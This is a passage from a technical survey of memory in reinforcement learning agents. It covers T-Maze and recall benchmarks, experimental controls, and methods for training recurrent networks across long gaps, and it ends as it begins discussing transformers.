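Nielsen repeated the T-Maze experiment with 100 runs for most corridor lengths, a stricter success criterion (95% correct) and a cap on training time. The LSTM succeeded in 79 of 100 runs at length 5, 39 at length 10 and one at length 70. The stricter criterion and the cap may explain some of the difference from the original results.

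Nielsen then changed two settings of the learning rule. One change further enlarged the differences between action values. The other shortened the reach of eligibility traces, which spread each value error over earlier steps. With these settings, the LSTM solved a corridor of 144 cells in 2 of 10 runs, and the experiment stopped there only for lack of time.

Exploration made a large difference too. Bakker's agents used a separate network to predict the size of the coming value errors from the current observation, and they explored more where it predicted large errors. In effect, they walked steadily through the corridor and experimented at the junction. When Nielsen replaced this with random actions 5% of the time, the success rate at length 5 dropped from 79% to 8%.

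Wierstra, Förster and colleagues (2009), in *Recurrent Policy Gradients*, kept the LSTM but trained it with policy gradients instead of value learning. Their agent solved corridors of up to 90 cells. In corridors longer than 40 cells, it needed less than a tenth as many steps as Bakker's agent. Wierstra and colleagues suggest that this maze has a simple policy but a value function that is needlessly complicated to learn.

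All these agents used LSTMs, but the longest corridor each could manage ranged from about 50 cells to at least 144. So the maze measures how well a whole learning system handles everything the maze requires, rather than how long an LSTM can hold a bit.

One of those requirements is getting to the junction. An agent that picks one of the four directions at random needs 4(k+1) steps on average to get from cell k to cell k+1, counting the start as cell 0. Reaching the junction at the end of a corridor of length N therefore takes 2N(N+1) steps on average, or about 9,900 when N is 70. Early in training, the gap is thousands of steps long and differs from episode to episode, and it shrinks to 70 only after the agent has learned to walk straight.

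The agent gets little help learning this, because the maze doesn't penalize a step back west. Such a step only delays the final reward by two steps, which lowers its value by 4% at Bakker's discount factor of 0.98. The agent must therefore solve a credit assignment problem and an exploration problem before it can begin on the memory problem.

### Mazes that separate the difficulties

The Passive T-Maze of Ni and colleagues avoids most of the credit assignment problem through its penalty for falling behind schedule. Let $x_{t+1}$ be the agent's position after its action at step $t$, counted from the sign at position 0, and let $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ be 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

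$$R_t = \frac{\mathbf{1}(x_{t+1} \ge t) - 1}{T-1} \quad \text{for } t \le T-1, \qquad R_T = \mathbf{1}(\text{agent at goal}).$$

An agent that always walks east is at position $t$ after step $t$, so an agent that wastes a step is behind schedule for the rest of the episode.

In the Active T-Maze, the sign is still at position 0 but the agent starts at position 1. The rewards before the turn are

$$R_1 = 0, \qquad R_t = \frac{\mathbf{1}(x_{t+1} \ge t-1) - 1}{T-2} \quad \text{for } 2 \le t \le T-1.$$

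This schedule allows exactly enough time to step west to the sign and then walk to the junction.

Running both mazes at the same length helps show why an agent fails. If it solves the Passive maze but scores 0.5 in the Active one, it can walk to the junction and remember the sign but hasn't learned to go and look at the sign first. The scores also distinguish guessing from not walking, since an agent that reaches the junction and guesses scores 0.5, while one that falls behind from the first step scores −1.

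However, a single random action can ruin an episode in these mazes. In the Passive maze, an agent that wastes even one step reaches the junction too late to turn. Suppose it acts at random 1% of the time, and three of the four directions waste a step. In a maze with $T = 1500$, it will reach the junction on time in only about one episode in 80,000. Exploration has to become rarer as the maze gets longer, or the agent will hardly ever see the reward that depends on memory.

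### Recall without a maze

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, which includes a memory test without any walking, called the memory chain. In its simplest version, the agent sees the pair $(c_t, t/N)$ at step $t$ of an $N$-step episode. The cue $c_1$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $c_t$ is 0 at every later step. The actions are also +1 and −1, but only the last one affects the reward, which is 1 if the action matches the cue and −1 if it doesn't. The agent doesn't have to navigate or explore, and it can tell from $t/N$ when to answer.

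Osband and colleagues train an agent for 10,000 episodes at each of several lengths from 1 to 100. They count a length as passed if the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward is below 75% of a random agent's. An agent that guesses for 7,500 episodes and is perfect afterwards would score exactly 75%, so the result depends on how fast the agent learns as well as on its memory.

The two agents without recurrence learned nothing at any length above 1. A recurrent agent did well at lengths up to 30 but guessed at longer ones, because it was trained with backpropagation through time truncated at 30 steps.

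*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) also describes the version with several bits, in which researchers can vary the number of bits and the length of the gap separately.

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) provides a wider range of recall tasks, including Repeat First and Autoencode from the previous section. In a third, Repeat Previous, the agent sees one of four values at every step and has to output the value from $k$ steps earlier. This takes $2k$ bits of memory if the values are independent and equally likely, and the contents change at every step. An agent can do well on Repeat First and badly on Repeat Previous, because remembering one value doesn't require updating an ordered list.

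Tasks that look more like navigation reintroduce difficulties other than memory. In MiniGrid-Memory, the agent has to find an object in a small room, walk to a junction and turn towards a matching object. According to *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, success at step $t$ earns $1 - 0.9\,t/T$ and failure earns 0, so an agent that always chooses correctly but takes all $T$ available steps gets only 0.1. On a task like this, the share of correct choices measures memory better than the average reward does.

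### Controls

A score means little without the memoryless baseline. For a binary cue with equally likely values, the baseline is 50% correct, which gives an average reward of 0.5 in the Passive T-Maze and 0 in the memory chain. An agent can exceed this baseline by luck. Nielsen took 541 correct turns in 1,000 episodes as the sign that an agent had begun to learn. An agent that only guesses gets at least that many in about one of every 200 sets of 1,000 episodes.

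A memoryless agent is still worth training because the calculated baseline may be wrong. Morad and colleagues include an ordinary feedforward network for this purpose, and a second one that also receives the number of the current step. If the second network does as well as a recurrent one, the recurrent network may have learned only to choose actions based on the step number. They found that memoryless agents could compete with recurrent ones on some of their maze tasks. An agent can explore many mazes by following the walls, and occasional random actions get it out of loops.

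The test also needs a comparison agent that sees the missing information. Tao and colleagues built their POBAX benchmark around this comparison. They call a task memory improvable if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less when other factors are roughly equal. In their T-Maze, two digits of the observation show the goal's side, but only at the start. In the fully observed version, the same digits show it at every step. If an agent can't solve even that version, its failures in the ordinary maze aren't evidence of poor memory.

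The upper limit has to be one that an agent with memory could reach. In Battleship, for example, the agent fires at hidden ships and learns only whether its last shot hit. An agent that can see the ships will never miss, and an agent that relies on memory cannot match that. Tao and colleagues describe a fairer comparison, in which the agent sees a record of all its earlier hits and misses.

The networks being compared should also be as similar as possible. In RockSample, a rover uses an unreliable sensor to tell good rocks from bad ones. Tao and colleagues gave a recurrent network even to the agent that saw the latest reading for every rock, because it learned better that way. They attributed this to the recurrent network being better at fitting functions, but the agent may also have benefited from combining several readings of the same rock. Training the same recurrent network with its memory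 state reset at every step could distinguish between these explanations.

Training settings can also hide a benefit of memory. The results of Morad and colleagues suggest that memory doesn't help in Battleship, but Tao and colleagues found that it does. Tao's group attributes such disagreements to differences in tuning and test procedure. They searched over learning settings separately for each type of agent, usually with a few random seeds, and then ran the best settings with 30 seeds.

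Testing several gap lengths makes failures easier to explain. If Osband and colleagues had tried only a length of 50, they would have seen a recurrent agent guessing and might have concluded that it had no useful memory. The sudden drop after 30 steps suggested that the truncation was the cause. A gradual decline like the one Bakker saw suggests instead that learning becomes less reliable as the gap grows.

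Finally, ten runs per condition, as in several of these studies, is a small sample. An agent that learns the task in three runs out of four will succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. If the true success rate is 1%, as it may have been for Nielsen at length 70, ten runs will usually contain no successes. Averages can also mislead, because a mean score of 0.75 in the Passive T-Maze could come from agents that all recall the sign unreliably or from a group where half recall it perfectly and half guess. It is better to report how many runs solved the task.

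### Changing the memory requirement and nothing else

Lengthening the corridor in a memory task forces the agent to remember for longer, but it also lengthens the walk and delays the reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, raise this objection to the usual ways of making memory tasks harder. They instead start from a fully observed task and scramble its observations in a way that an agent with memory can undo.

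If $s_t$ is the original state, the agent sees

$$z_t = s_t + w\, s_{t-1}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad s_t = z_t - w z_{t-1} + w^2 z_{t-2} - \cdots$$

Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the best policy for the original task is still optimal, so an agent that recovers $s_t$ can then use that policy. The weight $w$ takes the values 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and 1, and older observations matter more as $w$ increases.

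Since $s_t = z_t - w s_{t-1}$, the agent can keep just its last estimate of the state and update it, instead of storing all the old observations. The size of any error in that estimate is multiplied by $w$ at each step. With $w = 1/2$, an error falls to about a thousandth of its size in ten steps, but with $w = 1$ it never shrinks. The main difficulty is therefore storing the estimate precisely, rather than storing a lot of information.

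In the simplest of these tasks, the state is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each of 256 steps, and the agent has to choose which of eight equal intervals contains it. The reward is immediate and the agent's choices have no later effects, so memory is the only plausible reason that scores fell steadily as $w$ increased.

The method worked less well on a version of the pole-balancing task, where performance declined less. In a variant that subtracts the previous state instead of adding it, performance jumped back up at the highest level. The observation is then the change from one state to the next, which seems to be easier to learn from. Other aspects of learning can change even when the optimal policy stays the same.

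Wang, Li and colleagues also built the opposite case: they left the observations unchanged and delayed the rewards. The best policy still needs no memory, and networks with memory did no better than a feedforward network. If an agent does badly on such a task, the problem is credit assignment or distraction by irrelevant history.

### How agents pass without remembering

Even with these controls, an agent may beat the memoryless baseline without holding the cue in its memory state.

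The cue may leak into later observations. Morad and colleagues treat the agent's previous action as part of the current observation, so even a network with no memory can use the copying trick in Repeat First. To look for leaks, one can train a classifier to guess the cue from the observation at the moment of decision. If the test is sound, the classifier should do no better than chance. The classifier should also be tried on the last few observations together, since a leak like the one in the pole-balancing task appears only over several steps.

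The agent can also store the cue in the world, for example by walking along a different wall depending on the sign. A corridor one cell wide, with cells that all look the same, prevents this. But in Bakker's maze, an agent that can see a step counter can leave the start immediately if the sign shows north and wait one step if it shows south. At the junction, it can then tell from the counter which sign it saw. Waiting reduces its reward by 0.1, but it earns 4 for the correct turn without needing any memory. This trick fails in the Passive T-Maze, where there is no time to wait, and in the memory chain, where the agent's actions can't affect the counter.

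With transformers, the gap may be shorter than the context window. Tao and colleagues recommend their T-Maze as a quick check and use a corridor of length 10, while their transformer's default window is 128 steps. The agent can look the sign up directly, so success shows that it can find the right item in its window. That is a reasonable thing to test, and Ni and colleagues deliberately made the window as long as the episode to test it over long gaps. But showing that the agent can carry information beyond the window requires a gap longer than the network's total reach. The transformer in POBAX has two layers by default and stores their past outputs, so it can reach back one window per layer, or about 256 steps in total.

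## Training a recurrent network to carry information across a long gap

A GRU can remember the sign in a T-Maze across a long corridor if its update gate opens at the sign and then stays almost shut. But the network has to learn this gating, and its initial weights usually make it forget the sign within a few steps.

### Why the training signal fades or explodes

Suppose that the sign appears at step $t-k$ and the agent turns the wrong way at step $t$. To learn from this error how it should have stored the sign, the network needs the derivative of its current memory state with respect to its state back then. This is the product from the formula for backpropagation through time, with one factor for each step of the gap:

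$$\frac{\mathrm{d}h_t}{\mathrm{d}h_{t-k}} = J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{t-k+1}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}.$$

Each $J_i$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one memory state with respect to the previous one. If every Jacobian multiplies the length of any vector by at most $\rho < 1$, the norm of the product is at most $\rho^k$. If the Jacobians keep stretching the same direction, the product grows exponentially. Hochreiter described the problem in a diploma thesis in 1991, and Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed it further in 1994, as Zucchet and Orvieto recount in *Recurrent neural networks* (2024).

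The simplest case is a single linear unit, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, whose Jacobian is $\lambda$. The derivative across 50 steps is $\lambda^{50}$, which is about 0.005 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 117 for $\lambda = 1.1$.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed a simple remedy for exploding gradients, called clipping, which scales the whole gradient down when its norm exceeds a threshold. Scaling the gradient up doesn't cure vanishing, because the gradient is a sum over past steps and scaling multiplies every term by the same factor. The term for the cue therefore remains a negligible part of the total.

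In gated networks, the factor along the direct path is the forget gate of an LSTM, or one minus the update gate of a GRU. Training can push this factor, $f$, close to 1, but with a bias of zero it starts near 0.5, which leaves about $0.5^{50} \approx 10^{-15}$ of a value after 50 steps. Keeping half of a value for 500 steps requires $f^{500} = 0.5$, or $f \approx 0.9986$. Since $f$ is the logistic function of the gate's input, this takes a bias of $\ln\frac{f}{1-f} \approx 6.6$. At a bias of zero, the share that survives 500 steps is about $10^{-150}$, and raising the bias slightly makes no measurable difference to it, so the gradient gives almost no information about which way to move the bias.

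Gated networks can still learn across moderate gaps when the data provide a clear signal. In *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002) trained an LSTM to distinguish 50-step gaps between spikes from 49-step gaps, without any shorter training examples. Their LSTM had added connections that let the gates read the cell state directly.

A network can remember something even when its gradient vanishes. In the linear unit, the share retained and the derivative are both $\lambda^k$, but in a nonlinear network they can differ. For example, the unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ climbs from 0.1 to about 0.96 within seven steps and stays there, and if it starts at −0.1, it settles at about −0.96. It can therefore store one bit indefinitely. At either resting point, however, its derivative is only about 0.17, so a training signal shrinks about sixfold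 with each step back in time. The bit survives small disturbances because the unit returns to its resting point, and for the same reason, small changes in how the network stored the bit barely affect the final state.

### Near 1, small changes have large effects

Zucchet and Orvieto describe a second difficulty, which remains even if gradients neither vanish nor explode along the gap. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so the effect of changing a weight compounds for as long as the memory lasts. For the gate that still holds half of a value after 500 steps, lowering the retention factor by 0.001 reduces the retained share from 0.50 to about 0.30, and raising it by 0.001 increases the share to about 0.82. With retention factor $\lambda$, the share retained after $k$ steps is $\lambda^k$, and its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $k\lambda^{k-1}$, which is about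 250 here.

For a linear unit whose inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, Zucchet and Orvieto's formulas reduce to

$$\operatorname{Var}(h_t) = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(s_t) = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3},$$

where $s_t$ is the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $\lambda$. Moving $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the memory about ten times as long. The typical size of the state roughly triples, while its typical sensitivity to $\lambda$ grows about 32-fold. Both effects are worse if successive inputs resemble one another. The error is thus almost flat where the unit forgets too fast and very steep near the right value, so a learning rate large enough to cross the flat part will overshoot the steep part.

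Training a different parameter makes the steep part less steep. Linear recurrent units (LRUs), the linear recurrences in most of the experiments below, use $\lambda = \exp(-\exp(\nu))$ and train $\nu$. The derivative of $\lambda^k$ with respect to $\nu$ is $\lambda^k \ln \lambda^k$, which equals −0.35 when the unit retains half of its value, regardless of the length of the gap. The logistic function in a gate has a similar effect. In the 500-step example, lowering the bias from 6.58 to 6.48 only reduces the retained share from 0.50 to 0.46. LRUs also multiply their inputs by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, which keeps the state from growing as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Neither technique helps in the flat part, where the parameter still has to change a lot with almost no gradient.

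It also helps if each unit feeds back only into itself, which makes the recurrence diagonal. Zucchet and Orvieto trained linear networks to imitate a random linear "teacher" whose memory length they could set. When the teacher's memory was long, an LRU did much better than a densely connected linear network, with a tenth as many parameters. They then turned one network into the other a step at a time and found that most of the improvement came from making the weight matrix nearly diagonal. Each weight in a dense matrix affects all the decay rates, so almost every weight is sensitive. A diagonal matrix confines the sensitivity to a few parameters. The Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, can then take small steps for those and larger ones for the rest.

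The rotation of a complex-valued unit remains a problem because an error of 0.001 radians per step adds up to half a radian after 500 steps. Zucchet and Orvieto found no reparametrization that fixed this without hurting learning.

### What truncation removes

Most agents truncate backpropagation through time to save memory and computation, and *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this truncated version as the current standard. The effect is easy to see in a linear unit with an input weight $B$. If the cue $x$ arrives once and zeros follow for $k$ steps,

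$$h = \lambda^k B x, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{d}h}{\mathrm{d}B} = \lambda^k x, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{d}h}{\mathrm{d}\lambda} = k\,\lambda^{k-1} B x.$$

The derivative for $\lambda$ is a sum of $k$ equal parts, one for each step at which the unit applied $\lambda$. Truncating backpropagation to the last $K$ steps of the gap keeps a fraction $K/k$ of this sum. The derivative for $B$ comes entirely from the step with the cue, so truncation removes all of it. So an agent trained with a short truncation can learn a long dependency only if it already happens to store the cue.

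The truncation length also overstates how far an agent can learn to look back if training cuts experience into separate chunks. If the boundaries fall at random, a cue and a decision 70 steps apart land in the same 100-step chunk only 30% of the time.

Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how strict this limit can be in a supervised test. Their networks had to classify sequences of 100 to 110 symbols by two or three marked symbols and their order. The researchers ran 3,000 randomly chosen configurations for each task and type of network. No LSTM solved a task unless the truncation length was long enough, although many had ample capacity.

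### Carrying the gradient forward

Real-time recurrent learning, which Williams and Zipser published in 1989, avoids the need to go back. It keeps the derivative of the memory state with respect to the recurrent parameters $\psi$ and updates it at every step along with the state:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}h_t}{\mathrm{d}\psi} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \psi} + J_t\, \frac{\mathrm{d}h_{t-1}}{\mathrm{d}\psi}.$$

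For the retention factor of the linear unit, this is $e_t = h_{t-1} + \lambda e_{t-1}$. In the 500-step example with a cue of size 1, $e_t$ reaches the full derivative, 250, at the end of the gap, whereas one-step truncation would give 0.5. The method requires neither the length of the gap nor any stored past observations.

In a dense network with $n$ units, however, every weight can affect every unit. There are about $n^2$ weights, so the method has to track about $n^3$ derivatives. Updating them takes about $n^4$ multiplications per step, which is over four billion for 256 units. In a diagonal network, each parameter affects only its own unit, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

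Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, designed recurrent trace units for this purpose. Each unit is a pair of real numbers that rotates by a learned angle and shrinks by a learned factor at every step, like one complex coordinate of an LRU. Unlike an LRU, it can also apply a nonlinear function. The restriction to a diagonal excludes few linear recurrences, because almost any dense one becomes diagonal after a change of coordinates if complex numbers are allowed.

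Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, tested trace units in agents that learn from each step once and then discard it. They used MemoryChain, the one-bit recall test from bsuite, with lengths from 2 to 128. Trace units with one-step truncation dropped to a return near zero, the level of guessing, at lengths above 16, and so did a GRU. Trace units with the exact gradient and otherwise identical settings stayed near the maximum up to 48 steps and did worse at 64, so the gradient must account for the difference. The results for short chains are hard to interpret because a feedforward network, which has no memory and should be guessing at every length, reportedly also dropped only after 16 steps. The results at 32 and 48 steps don't depend on those for short chains.

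An exact gradient can still vanish. When a unit loses the cue, its derivative shrinks too, however one computes it, so the agent's failure at longer lengths isn't surprising. Farr and colleagues also used the exact gradient only for the recurrent layer. They trained the layers in front of it with a one-step approximation, since tracking those layers' influence through all past states would take too much computation. This hardly matters in MemoryChain, where the cue arrives as a plain number. But if an agent had to recognise the sign in an image, a reward hundreds of steps later would give it no direct signal about how to do so.

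The stored derivatives also go stale, because the agent changes its weights at every step and part of each derivative was computed with older weights. Farr and colleagues measured this on a harder version of the task, in which the agent must report at each step the bit it saw 4, 8 or 16 steps earlier. Staleness was almost zero at 4 steps and greatest at 16, and it was worse for the algorithm that made larger weight updates. A correction that estimates how the weight changes affect the stored derivatives reduced the error and seemed to speed up learning at 16 steps.

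### Starting with slow gates

Since the flat region is so hard to cross, it makes sense to start on the other side of it. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, worked out where the gates should start by asking what happens when time slows down. If the inputs to a continuous-time recurrent network arrive more slowly by a factor $\alpha$, the network has to change more slowly by the same factor to compute the same thing. In discrete steps, the state then moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $\tilde h_t$, the value that the plain recurrent network would compute:

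$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \alpha\,(\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}).$$

If the speed varies, $\alpha$ has to depend on the inputs, which makes it an update gate. With a gate value of $1/T$, the unit keeps information for about $T$ steps.

Their method, chrono initialisation, gives each unit of an LSTM its own timescale $T$, drawn at random up to a maximum $T_{\max}$. The forget gate's bias starts at $\log(T-1)$ and the input gate's bias at $-\log(T-1)$, so the gates start near $1-1/T$ and $1/T$. Common practice is to start the forget gate's bias at 1 or 2, which gives a gate of about 0.73 or 0.88. After 50 steps, these gates retain a fraction of about $10^{-7}$ or $0.002$ of a value. A GRU needs only one bias, because its update gate controls both keeping and writing. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that chrono initialisation gives an LSTM the same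 balance between them at the start of training.

Tallec and Ollivier tested chrono initialisation on supervised tasks. In one, an LSTM read ten characters and had to reproduce them after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps. With a forget bias of 1, it did no better than a network without memory, but with chrono initialisation it did far better. When the network had to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, it learned seven times faster with chrono initialisation. The gains were small in text prediction, where recent characters matter most.

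These gains may not carry over to learning from reward. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) found in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* that LSTMs with chrono initialisation were always among the worst networks on their T-Mazes, although they did well on a supervised recall task. One possible reason is that the input gate also starts near $1/T$. With $T = 500$, the cue then changes the cell state by only about 0.002 until training opens the gate for it. Supervised training gives the network a consistent signal to amplify this small difference, while an agent has to detect that signal in noisy rewards.

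### Starting with several stable states

Lambrechts and colleagues instead looked for networks that already behave like the unit $\tanh(2h)$. When a network receives the same input repeatedly, its memory state usually settles at a resting point, called an attractor. If there is only one attractor, the network ends up there regardless of its earlier inputs, but if there are several, it can remain at a different one depending on those inputs and so hold the information indefinitely.

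To count a network's attractors, they took memory states from many histories, ran the network from each one with a constant input, and counted the distinct end points. Most ordinary networks started with one attractor. In GRU agents on a T-Maze of length 200, the number of attractors and the reward rose together during training. On supervised tasks, the error began to fall only when a network acquired several attractors.

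This correlation doesn't show which causes which, so they also intervened by "warming up" each network before training it on the task, using 100 gradient steps that pushed different histories towards different end points. After training to recall the first number of a sequence 50, 300 or 600 steps later, ordinary LSTMs, GRUs and similar networks had an average squared error above 0.5, while warmed-up ones had errors below 0.001. On T-Mazes of length 20, 100 and 200, warm-up helped more as the corridor got longer. At length 200, every type of warmed-up network except the chrono LSTM found the best policy before any ordinary one did. Each result comes from only three seeds, but the differences are large and appear in several types of network.

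Warm-up makes memory less precise, because a stored value moves to the nearest of a limited number of attractors. It didn't help networks classify images that they read one pixel at a time, and it made some of them worse. When Lambrechts and colleagues then warmed up only half of each layer, the networks were always among the best on the supervised tasks. Precision matters little in the T-Maze, since two attractors are enough to store one bit.

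### Memories with fixed timescales

Another option is to fix how the network retains information and train only what it does with it. Stepleton and colleagues built a chain of slow averages, or low-pass filters, in which each pool of units follows the one before it more slowly:

$$p^{(n)}_t = a_n\, p^{(n-1)}_t + (1-a_n)\, p^{(n)}_{t-1}, \qquad a_n = b^{-n}.$$

With $b = 2$, the eighth pool moves 1/256 of the way towards the seventh at each step. The effect of an event passes along the chain and peaks in each pool at a different time, so the pools provide a rough record of what happened when. No gradient passes through the slower pools. The network learns to read them with ordinary feedforward layers, so training doesn't require backpropagation over the gap.

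In Stepleton and colleagues' version of the T-Maze, the agent sees the cue in a small room and is then held for 280 steps in a place where nothing changes before it can walk to a goal. Only the low-pass agent learned this consistently, even with gradients cut every three steps. The LSTM didn't learn it reliably even with backpropagation over 300 steps. In a second task, Cued Catch, the agent learns at the start of each episode which of two falling blocks to catch for each of four cues, then plays 100 rounds of seven steps. Normally an LSTM could first learn to remember the rules for the earliest rounds and then gradually extend its memory. To prevent this, Stepleton and colleagues withheld all rewards for the first 40 rounds, so any useful memory had to last at least 280 steps. The LSTM then failed at every truncation length, while the low-pass agent learned fairly well.

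However, the cues in these tasks suit slow averages. The agent spends at least 50 steps in the room with the cue, so a pool that takes in 1/256 of its input per step moves at least 18% of the way towards that input. If the cue were visible for only one step, as in Bakker's maze, the pool would move 0.4% of the way.

Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, studied the simplest memory of this kind, a running average of the observations themselves:

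$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, y_t.$$

An observation from $j$ steps ago has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^j$. In a corridor of length $k$, as Eberhard and colleagues number it, the sign is $k-1$ steps old when the agent needs it, and $\lambda = (k-1)/k$ gives it the most weight. With $k = 70$, that weight is only 0.005. They prove that if $\lambda$ is a rational number between 0 and 1 and the observations are linearly independent vectors, two different finite histories never have the same average. The average therefore preserves the whole history in principle, but histories that differ only in the distant past have extremely close averages, and the readout has to be very sensitive to tell them apart.

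They also compared this memory with a window of recent observations. To predict the return in the T-Maze exactly, a window has to cover all $k$ steps, and the complexity of the set of functions one might learn from it grows exponentially with $k$. For the running average, it grows only like a power of $k$. With four possible observations, it grows like $4^k$ for the window and at most like $k^3$ for the average. The average therefore needs far fewer examples in a worst-case analysis, though a neural network that reads a window doesn't consider every possible function of it. In experiments with 50 seeds, a policy-gradient agent that received the current observation and one running average outperformed an agent with a window as long as the corridor when the corridor was long.

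Both methods depend on choosing suitable timescales in advance. Eberhard and colleagues set $\lambda$ from the known length of the corridor. Early in training, an agent that wanders may take far more steps than that to reach the junction, and by then its memory of the sign has almost completely faded. A chain of pools is less fragile because it covers many timescales.

### Freezing the whole recurrent network

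In October 2026, Wang and colleagues kept standard GRUs and LRUs fixed at their random initial weights. They still trained the layer that feeds the recurrent units, the readout, and a "mixer" after each recurrent unit, made up of a linear layer, normalisation and a simple nonlinearity.

On MemoryChain, they trained agents with the policy-gradient method PPO for 10 million steps, with five seeds at each delay. The delays doubled from one test to the next. The longest delays at which each network succeeded in every test episode were:

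| Network | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 128 | 128 |
| LRU | 512 | 256 |

A frozen GRU with gates near 0.5 would retain almost nothing for 128 steps along its direct path, so something else must preserve the cue. Wang and colleagues construct a small GRU whose gates always equal 0.5 but which can hold a value forever because it has several resting points. This shows that slow gates aren't necessary, but it doesn't show that their random GRUs worked this way. The trained input layer may also help, since it can change what the frozen gates receive during the gap. The task also makes the cue easier to preserve because, as they describe it, every later observation is zero, so no new input interferes. The normalisation in the mixer can then amplify a faint trace of the cue.

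On 18 settings from POPGym, with ten seeds each, the frozen LRU had an average return of 0.464 and the trained LRU 0.458. The frozen GRU got 0.386, about 89% of the trained GRU's return. Some settings are easy for all recurrent agents and others are too hard for any, which brings the averages closer together. Individual tasks differ more:

| Task | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU | No memory |
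|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat First, medium | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.66 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Repeat First, hard | −0.59 | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| Repeat Previous, medium | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.39 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| Repeat Previous, hard | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Minesweeper, easy | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Stateless CartPole, hard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

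The frozen GRU's score of 0.40 on Repeat First has a standard deviation of 0.59 across seeds, so some runs probably learned the task and others didn't. On simulated robot control with hidden positions or velocities, the frozen networks kept 92% to 95% of the trained networks' returns. On four tasks with image observations, the frozen LRU scored 0.69 and the trained one 0.62. The frozen agents' learning rate on these image tasks was six times that of the trained agents, so freezing wasn't the only difference.

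When Wang and colleagues also froze the mixers, the POPGym average fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU. These agents had two recurrent layers, and the first mixer determines what enters the second layer's memory. Training the first mixer can therefore improve what the agent stores as well as how it reads its memory.

Frozen networks have also failed. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj, in which agents with frozen plain recurrent networks and GRUs failed at accumulating evidence and at two counting tasks. That study used a different learning algorithm, which may be part of the reason, but counting is also harder for a fixed memory than holding one cue, because each event has to change the count by the same amount whenever it happens. In a unit that retains 99% per step, an event from 70 steps ago counts about half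 as much as a new one, so the unit can't distinguish two old events from one new one. A readout could correct for this by combining units with different decay rates, but it would have to learn a precise combination. The newer experiments don't settle the matter, because all four agents scored only 0.26 to 0.31 on the one image task that involves counting, well below their scores on the other three tasks.

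### Holding the cue or using it

The MemoryChain results suggest that the bottleneck depends on the length of the gap. Up to 128 steps, a random GRU preserves the cue well enough that the agent only has to learn to use it. At 256 steps, neither the random GRU nor the trained one succeeded reliably, although a gate of 0.997 would keep about half of the cue over that gap. Truncation probably doesn't explain this, since the agents trained on stretches of 1,024 steps. Training evidently failed to find the slower gates, so the bottleneck at this length was probably learning to retain the cue. The LRU could bridge 256 steps with its random initial weights and 512 after training.

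This fits the other experiments. Warm-up and low-pass pools both provide long retention before the agent starts learning from reward, and both helped most on the longest gaps. In Stepleton and colleagues' tasks, the agent with fixed retention learned to use a cue from 280 steps earlier, so the rewards were enough to teach that use. The LSTM had the same rewards and was trained with backpropagation through enough steps, but it also had to learn to retain the cue.

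The POPGym results show that long retention isn't enough when other observations follow the cue. The LRU remembered for longer than the GRU on MemoryChain, but on the medium version of Repeat First, the trained LRU did no better than an agent without memory, while the trained GRU scored 0.66. New cards keep arriving in that task, and an LRU adds each one to its state in the same way as the first, whereas a GRU can use its gates to let in less of the later cards. The LRU did better than the GRU on Repeat Previous, where the agent has to keep a running list of recent values.

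A frozen copy of the network is therefore a simple control for any memory experiment. If it does as well as the trained network, the score provides no evidence that the agent learned to retain anything. If both fail at the same gap, one can retrain the network, starting it with slower gates or more attractors. An improvement would suggest that retention was the problem. If nothing changes, the difficulty may lie in what enters the memory or in how the agent reads it.

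## Using a transformer instead of a recurrent network

A recurrent network has to hold the cue through every step of the gap, and training often fails to find weights that do this. A transformer whose context window covers the gap stores every step, so it only has to learn to attend to the cue when it reaches the junction.

### A direct path to the cue

Suppose that attention gives the sign a weight of $\alpha$ at the junction. Let $v_s$ be the sign's value vector, $\bar v$ the weighted average of the other values, and $e_s$ the score for how well the sign's key matches the query. Then

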